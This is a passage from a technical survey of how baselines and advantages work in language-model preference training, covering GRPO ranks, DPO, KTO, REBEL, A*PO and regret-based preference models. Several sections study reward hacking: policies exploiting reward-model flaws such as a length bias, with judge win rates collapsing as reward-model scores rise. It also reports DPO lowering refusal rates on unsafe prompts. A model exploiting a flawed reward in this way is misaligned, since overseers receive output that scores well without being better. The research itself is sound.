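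Without ties, the mean of these values is always 1/2, however good the policy is. Gao and colleagues studied scores that depend on the rest of the group. They point out that training can't raise such an average, yet GRPO still shifts the policy towards answers that tend to beat its current ones.

Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores, which sometimes matters. The worst of four answers gets a 0 whether it contains a dangerous mistake or is only slightly duller than the other three. Ranks also exaggerate tiny differences between near-identical answers, much as dividing by the spread of scores does.

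Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on writing tasks using GRPO with two existing reward models, once with their scores and once with ranks computed from those scores. A third version used a new reward model that reads several answers together and ranks them.

| Reward model | WritingBench, raw scores | WritingBench, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM-8B | 73.12 | 74.71 |
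| New ranking model | – | 81.33 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of ranks, a gain of 0.8 and 1.6 points. The much larger gain in the last row is weak evidence about ranks because the reward model also changed. In mathematics, the method always ranks right answers above wrong ones. A control version kept this rule but ordered the answers randomly within each set. Average accuracy was 36.3 percent with GRPO, 37.5 with random order and 38.0 with the ranking model, so most of the gain over GRPO did not depend on how the ranking model ordered answers within each set.

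*GOPO* (2026) reports a similarly modest benefit from using ranks on Qwen3-4B. Training with ranks reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 175, and a language model judge preferred the step-175 model's answers to the final GRPO model's 52 percent of the time.

### Differences of scale and inconsistent preferences

Subtracting a baseline does not change the gaps between scores, and the same gap can mean different things on different prompts. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one answer, not how much better they think it is. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 if 80 percent prefer the first answer, and 4.60 if 99 percent do. A small but obvious flaw can therefore produce advantages more than three times as large as a serious flaw that many labellers overlook. If all labellers agree, there is no best-fitting gap because,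 as Niu and colleagues show, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only regularisation or the end of training then limits the gap.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares using one Bradley-Terry scale for all prompts to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker, because some prompts are harder to judge than others. It suggests that the reward model could also learn a variance. Dividing scores by each group's spread equalizes the scales, but it also changes the prompts' weights and amplifies noise.

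People's preferences may not fit any set of scores, for example if most people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting scores then depend on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. If B is by far the most common answer, most comparisons pair it with A or C, so A gets the highest score. If C is by far the most common, B gets the highest score. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the order the reward model learned.

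### Errors that survive centring

A reward model's score can be written as the answer's true quality plus an error. The average gradient is the covariance between the score and the log-probability gradient g, so it splits in the same way:

Cov(r, g) = Cov(quality, g) + Cov(error, g)

A per-prompt baseline removes the part of the reward model's error that is the same for all answers to a prompt, but the rest stays in the gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a reward model that favours length. Subtracting the same baseline from the scores of a longer and a shorter answer doesn't change the difference between them, so the longer answer keeps the extra score it got for its length.

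The table shows a group of four answers with true qualities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The reward model scores the first three correctly but gives the fourth 5.0, because of a flaw that the answer triggers. PAR uses a reference answer that scores 0.5. The program subtracts the group mean in every row.

| Advantage computed from | Quality 0.6 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.4 | Quality 0.3, exploits the flaw |
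|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Score | −1.03 | −1.13 | −1.23 | +3.38 |
| Score, divided by the spread | −0.53 | −0.58 | −0.63 | +1.73 |
| Rank | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| PAR | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.15 | +0.37 |

The outlier raises the mean to 1.625, so the three honest answers have negative advantages when the program uses the scores directly. Using ranks makes the best honest answer's advantage positive again. But the worst answer has the largest advantage with all four methods, so they all make it more likely. Once most answers exploit the flaw, the group mean rises, and a rare honest answer gets a large negative advantage.

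*GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, likewise warns that a reward model that ranks answers incorrectly misleads a policy trained with GRPO.

Fu and colleagues observed this kind of failure in practice. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for about one pass through a preference dataset, using different transformations of the reward model's score. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained models' responses with the initial model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday instructions, to produce win rates corrected for response length.

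| Reward | Win rate against the initial model | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2008 |
| Minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3183 |
| Minus running minimum, divided by running range | 67.0% | 1159 |
| Log-sigmoid of the score minus a high reference score | 47.6% | 1556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1207 |

With the raw score, the reward model's ratings kept rising while the judge's ratings collapsed. Subtracting the running mean didn't help. PPO uses a critic, so even the raw-score run had a baseline that could adapt to the prompt.

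Centring does not explain the difference between success and failure, since the version in the fourth row also consists of a subtraction and a division. The range of a set of scores is always at least twice their standard deviation, so this version gives smaller rewards, and PPO's penalty for moving away from the initial model has more influence. Increasing that penalty tenfold also lowered the reward model's score and raised the win rate. PAR may benefit in the same way, because the sigmoid shrinks every gap between scores to a quarter or less. The sigmoid also flattens out at high scores. An answer that scores 5 above the reference already gets a reward of 0.993, so exploiting the flaw further adds almost nothing. PAR's benefit was smaller with GRPO than with PPO, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that much of it comes from keeping the critic stable.

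Combining several reward models can remove errors that only one of them makes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each pretraining seed. Groups of five models with different pretraining seeds worked better than groups that shared one, and both worked better than single models. Errors common to all five models remained, so summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for general quality, and assistants overused stock answer formats.

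## Learning directly from preferred and rejected answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on people's choices without an intermediate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a single loss and no reinforcement learning. A baseline appears in the derivation, but it cancels because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the program never subtracts one.

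### The optimal penalised value

DPO starts from the usual goal of preference training, which is a high score without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage. For one prompt x, the goal is to maximise the policy's average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

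The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

To see why it is the best, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the goal turns the average penalised score of any policy π into

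β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*)

The KL term is zero only when π equals π*, so β log Z(x) is the highest average penalised score that any policy can reach. Writing it as V*(x) and rearranging once more gives

β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − V*(x)

The right-hand side is a raw score minus a value that depends only on the prompt. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) call this difference the optimal advantage in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. The best policy makes an answer more likely than the reference policy does if and only if this advantage is positive.

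Suppose the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, one scoring 1 and the other 0. With β = 1, Z is (e + 1)/2 = 1.859 and V* is 0.620.

| β | V* | Advantage of the answer scoring 1 | Advantage of the answer scoring 0 | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.931 | +0.069 | −0.931 | above 0.999, below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.620 | +0.380 | −0.620 | 0.731, 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.512 | +0.488 | −0.512 | 0.525, 0.475 |

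V* is close to the best available score when the penalty is weak and close to the reference policy's average of 0.5 when it is strong. At β = 1, the optimal policy's average score is 0.731 and its penalty is 0.111, so V* is 0.620. V* is therefore not the average score of either policy and, unlike ordinary advantages, these don't average to zero. They average −0.120 over the reference policy's answers and +0.111 over the optimal policy's.

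Adding 10 to both scores multiplies Z by e^(10/β) and raises V* by 10. The advantages and the optimal probabilities stay the same, so the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt doesn't affect the optimal policy.

### The DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The Bradley-Terry model of people's choices needs only the difference between two scores, though, and V*(x) is the same in both. Replacing π* with the policy being trained gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

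−log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

In the example with β = 1, the difference inside the sigmoid for the optimal policy is 0.380 − (−0.620) = 1, which equals the difference between the scores.

Let m be the difference inside the sigmoid. One gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

β · (1 − σ(m)) · (g_w − g_l)

where g_w and g_l are the two answers' log-probability gradients. σ(m) is the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, gives to the choice people actually made. The preferred answer's multiplier is thus its result, 1, minus its predicted chance of winning, and the rejected answer's multiplier is 0 minus its own predicted chance. Before training, m is zero and the multipliers are +0.5 and −0.5. Once m reaches 2 they have shrunk to +0.12 and −0.12. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting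 can make the model degenerate.

The model's predicted chance that an answer wins a comparison acts as a baseline. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an answer becomes more likely when its true chance of winning exceeds that prediction. Even an answer that wins 70 percent of its comparisons becomes less likely if the model predicts 80 percent.

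In the original tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of forum posts over human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's summaries at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 percent of comparisons. These results don't isolate the effect of removing the baseline, because DPO also removed the reward model, the critic and fresh sampling.

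Rafailov and colleagues connect V* to earlier practice. Developers who subtracted the score of a human-written answer were, on this view, estimating V* from a single sample, to keep the policy gradient from becoming too noisy. (A single sample from the reference policy estimates the average score, 0.5 in the example, and so falls short of V* on average.)

### Credit for single tokens

The same algebra works one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that for the optimal policy

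β · log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s′ is the text after token a. This is the temporal-difference error from the discussion of critics, with optimal penalised values in place of a critic's predictions. When one adds it up over an answer, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving the answer's total score minus the value of the prompt.

For example, suppose an answer has two steps and β = 1. The reference policy picks opening A or B with equal probability. After A, it succeeds half the time, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. After B, it always scores 0. The value is 0.620 after A, 0 after B, and log((e^0.620 + 1)/2) = 0.357 at the prompt. Choosing A has an advantage of +0.263, and then succeeding has an advantage of +0.380. These advantages add up to 0.643, which is the score minus the value at the prompt (1 − 0.357).

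A policy trained only on comparisons of whole answers can therefore contain advantages for single tokens. In a hand-picked example, the 2024 paper takes a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changes the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. A DPO-trained model's log-ratios were low on the altered words and hardly changed on the rest. The theory guarantees these token-level advantages only if the comparisons cover enough answers to determine the whole policy.

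### Why both answers can become less likely

Cancelling V* removes a quantity that nobody can compute, but it also removes the only link between an answer's score and its absolute probability. The loss then depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.693 |
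| Policy A | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.095 |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.095 |

Both trained policies make the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. But Policy B halves the probability of the preferred answer and moves most of the remaining probability to answers that no one compared.

If every answer had its own parameter, a DPO step would always make the preferred answer more likely. In a network with shared parameters, a small step changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

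‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term comes from making the preferred answer more likely, and the second from making the rejected answer less likely. If the two answers' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's is larger, the second term outweighs the first and the preferred answer becomes less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it in a very small setting. Models had to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. The researchers first used supervised training on the preferred token, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

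| Model | Pair | Preferred token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, the preferred and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability went to tokens that mean something else. The network represents each token as a vector, and the update moves in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. For No and Never, much of what the two vectors share cancels, and the remainder can point towards Yes.

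The effect matters more when the answers are refusals. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained each model with DPO on its own pairs. The refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For over 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour a very similar one. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

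*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fall on test data as well as on the training pairs.

### Whether the fall is a fault

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) argue that some of the fall is expected. The average log-ratio over the reference policy's own answers is minus the KL divergence between the reference and the trained policy, so it is negative whenever the two differ. In the example with scores of 1 and 0, it drops to −0.120. Developers often prepare the reference policy by supervised training on the preferred answers. To the extent that those answers then resemble samples from the reference policy, their average log-ratio must fall too. Results from a 2.8-billion-parameter model matched this prediction: the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected answers declined with the supervised stage, but the preferred answers' log-ratio stayed above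 zero without it.

However, this argument is about averages and doesn't show which answers gain the lost probability. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in base models that had skipped the supervised stage. They accept that displacement is often harmless, because DPO works well for general instruction following. Displacement can be harmful in tasks where an answer close to the preferred one is acceptable but the answers that gain probability are not.

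### Two remedies

The first remedy is to choose more distinct pairs. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the CHES score, that has the same form as the expression above, with the network's internal states in place of the gradients:

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the internal states over the tokens of each answer. The researchers sorted preference pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512. The preferred answers' log-probability fell further in subsets with higher scores and rose in subsets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not show this relationship with the fall. Pairs with long rejected answers tend to score high, because internal states of different answers mostly point in similar directions and a longer answer adds up more of them.

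For the refusal task, keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting for length, raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. This suggests that most of the pairs in that dataset harmed training, at least with this loss.

The second remedy adds a supervised term that directly rewards a higher log-probability for the preferred answer. With β = 1 and a weight of 0.2 on the new term, the multipliers in the first step change from +0.5 and −0.5 to +0.7 and −0.5. If the preferred answer scores 1 and the rejected one 0, this is equivalent to lowering the baseline from 0.5 to 0.42 and enlarging the step by a fifth. The baseline shift would average out on fresh samples, but it persists in DPO because the pairs are stored, just as the imitation term persists when a program lowers the baseline on off-policy data.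 In the refusal experiments, the supervised term prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates further.

### KTO's reference point

Several methods reintroduce a reference value, so they can learn from answers that aren't paired. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) took the idea from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They describe DPO as using one rejected answer as that point. KTO instead uses the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, averaged over everything the policy might write.

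Let ℓ be an answer's log-ratio and z₀ the reference point. Training raises σ(β(ℓ − z₀)) for desirable answers and σ(β(z₀ − ℓ)) for undesirable ones, and weights the two kinds separately.

At the optimum of the penalised objective, β(ℓ − z₀) is the ordinary advantage: the answer's score minus the optimal policy's average score. V* is in every log-ratio, so it cancels when z₀ is subtracted. In the earlier example, the advantages of +0.380 and −0.620 become 1 − 0.731 = +0.269 and 0 − 0.731 = −0.731.

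KTO nevertheless uses the reference point z₀ differently from a policy-gradient baseline. The label alone determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely. The program treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, and z₀ affects only the size of the step, which is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) with u = β(ℓ − z₀). That factor is 0.25 when the log-ratio ℓ equals z₀ and 0.02 when u is 4, so answers with log-ratios far from z₀ in either direction have little influence. The estimate of z₀ is also rough because, as *SLIME* (2026) describes, programs compute it from mismatched outputs in the training batch instead of sampling new answers to each prompt.

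Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example and report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90 percent fewer desirable examples. The results for small models are weak evidence, because in their first comparison of methods, no preference training improved much on supervised training below 13 billion parameters. That comparison included an offline version of PPO that gave preferred answers a score of +1 and rejected ones −1. This version did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, where it did much worse.

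### REBEL and A*PO

REBEL, from 2024, keeps the pairs but replaces the choice between them with two actual scores. It minimises

[β · (ℓ_1 − ℓ_2) − (r_1 − r_2)]²

where ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 are the answers' log-ratios. V* cancels as in DPO, but the size of the gap now matters. If people always prefer one answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows. REBEL's loss is lowest when that gap is exactly (r_1 − r_2)/β. It still doesn't fix the level of either probability, and Razin and colleagues list it among the losses to which their analysis of displacement applies.

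A*PO, by Brantley and colleagues (2025), estimates V* and so gives every answer its own target. By Ritter and colleagues' account, it samples G answers from the reference policy and computes

V̂ = β · log((1/G) · Σ_i e^(r_i/β))

It then trains the policy to minimise [β · ℓ − (r − V̂)]² for each answer. Policy B from the table above could not get a low loss this way, because the preferred answer's log-ratio would have to be positive if its score exceeded V̂.

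With two right answers out of eight, V̂ is 0.357 at β = 1 and 0.861 at β = 0.1. When β is small, the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample contains any right answers. If the reference policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, V* at β = 0.1 is 0.540. A sample of eight has no right answers 92 percent of the time, which gives a V̂ of 0, and a sample with one right answer gives 0.792. With the true value, the target is for right answers to be about 100 times as likely, which raises their probability from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. With a V̂ of 0, they would have to be 22,000 times as likely, which is impossible.

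A*PO trains on answers from the current policy, so an error in V̂ averages out of the gradient like an error in any other baseline, but this isn't true for older samples. OAPL, a method by Ritter and colleagues, uses the same loss on older samples, with the sampler itself as the reference policy. In programming experiments, the sampler lagged behind the trained policy by as many as 400 gradient steps. OAPL still matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a form of GRPO, using about a third as many generated answers. It also beat GRPO with importance ratios on three sets of competition problems. The errors in V̂ were therefore tolerable in these experiments, although the comparisons don't separate the effect of estimating V* from the effects of the squared loss and the penalty.

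### GRPO with two answers

*It Takes Two* (2025) claims in its subtitle that GRPO is secretly DPO, and reports that GRPO with groups of two performs about as well as with groups of 16. When two answers have different scores, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1, regardless of the size of the gap. The average update is then (g_w − g_l)/2, which is in the same direction as a DPO step on that pair. Before any training, the two updates differ only by the factor β.

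After that, DPO's multiplier shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair, while GRPO's stays at 0.5 as long as the scores differ. DPO also uses a reference policy in every step, but GRPO uses one only if the program adds a penalty.

The larger difference is that GRPO samples new answers from the model during training. If an update moves probability from No to Yes, the next groups contain more Yes answers, and if a grader gives them low scores, training makes Yes less likely again. DPO on stored pairs can't correct the shift this way because Yes never appears in the data.

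Fresh sampling also gives groups of two a convenient property with right-or-wrong scores. If p is the success rate, a group has one right and one wrong answer with probability 2p(1 − p), and the average update is

2p(1 − p) · (g_right − g_wrong)/2 = p(1 − p) · (g_right − g_wrong)

This is exactly the gradient of p. Every untied group of two has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it doesn't shift weight between prompts as it does in larger groups. However, groups of two tie more often.

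A closer relative of DPO appears when the two scores include the penalty. Cao and colleagues show that subtracting the group mean from penalised scores is equivalent to minimising their variance within the group. For two answers, that variance is

(1/2) · [(r_1 − r_2) − β · (ℓ_1 − ℓ_2)]²

which is half of REBEL's loss. DPO fits the same difference between log-ratios to a choice instead of to a difference between scores. "GRPO is DPO" is therefore a fair description of one step on one pair, and a poor one of a whole training run.

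### Preferences as judgements of regret

All these methods assume that people prefer the answer with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) questioned this in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. They studied choices between segments, which are short stretches of behaviour that may start in different situations and stop before the task is done. The usual model adds up the rewards inside each segment. They proposed that people instead judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. If actions have predictable results, then

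regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the segment + V*(end))

where V* is now the value under the best policy, without a penalty. This is minus the sum of the optimal advantages of the segment's actions.

A walker on a long road receives a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for reaching a goal, so the value at a distance of d steps from the goal is 10 − d.

| Segment of three steps | Summed reward | Regret |
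|---|---|---|
| Starts 5 steps away, walks towards the goal | −3 | 0 |
| Starts 5 steps away, walks in the wrong direction | −3 | 6 |
| Starts 1 step away, steps back, returns and reaches the goal | +7 | 2 |

Summed reward doesn't distinguish the first two segments, but under the regret model a person picks the first with probability σ(6), or 99.8 percent. The two models rank the first and third segments in opposite order. The third has a much higher total only because it began next to the goal, just as a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can outscore a good answer to a hard one.

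Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching participants a grid-world delivery game and asking them to choose between pairs of short segments. The experimenters had set the rewards, so they could compute both quantities for every segment. Regret predicted the choices better. Reward functions learned under the regret model also led to policies better aligned with what the participants were trying to achieve. This is direct evidence about human judgement, but it comes from one small game whose rules the participants had just learned.

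### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people do judge by regret, a program that fits summed rewards to their choices learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of a reward. For the walker, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away. Knox and colleagues examined the consequences in a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023).

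Using these numbers as rewards is harmless in principle, because they equal the true reward plus V* after the step minus V* before it, and adding such a difference doesn't change the best policy. But every step's number may be too high by the same amount, which can't be detected by comparing segments of equal length. If all three are too high by 1.1, standing still earns +0.1 per step, and a walker that maximises the total stands still forever, because it would stop earning reward once it reached the goal.

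Knox and colleagues found that fitting the function to avoid this error makes the mistake fairly harmless. It is simpler to treat the function as an advantage function and take the action with the highest advantage in each situation. The constant is the same for every action, so it can't change that choice.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go a step further and never fit the advantage separately. If the objective includes a bonus for entropy with weight α, the optimal advantage of an action is α · log π*(a | s). Their loss therefore puts the policy's own log-probabilities into the regret model:

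−log σ(Σ_w α · log π(a | s) − Σ_l α · log π(a | s))

The sums run over the actions in the preferred and rejected segments, and the full version discounts later actions. The formula looks like DPO without a reference policy, but Contrastive Preference Learning can compare segments that start and stop anywhere, because its preference model consists of advantages and has no V* to cancel. DPO needs both answers to start from the same prompt and run to the end so that V* cancels.

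The method is therefore only as sound as the regret model. If some participants judge by summed reward, they will prefer the third segment in the table to the first, and the program will reinforce stepping away from the goal. People also can't judge regret unless they know what good behaviour would have been. A viewer who doesn't know where the goal is can't tell the first two segments apart either. The policy a viewer imagines continuing the segment may also not be the optimal one.

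For complete answers to the same prompt, regret and summed reward predict the same choices. The starting values are equal and the final values are zero, so the two differ only by a constant. Ordinary language-model preference data therefore can't be used to tell which model is right, but comparisons between partial conversations or between steps of an agent's work could be.

As with DPO, adding the same amount to both log-probability sums leaves the Contrastive Preference Learning loss unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues found that, also as with DPO, the way the log-probability terms changed during training depended on the starting point. In a robotic bin-picking task, the terms fell if the policy had first learned to imitate the data and rose if it had not.
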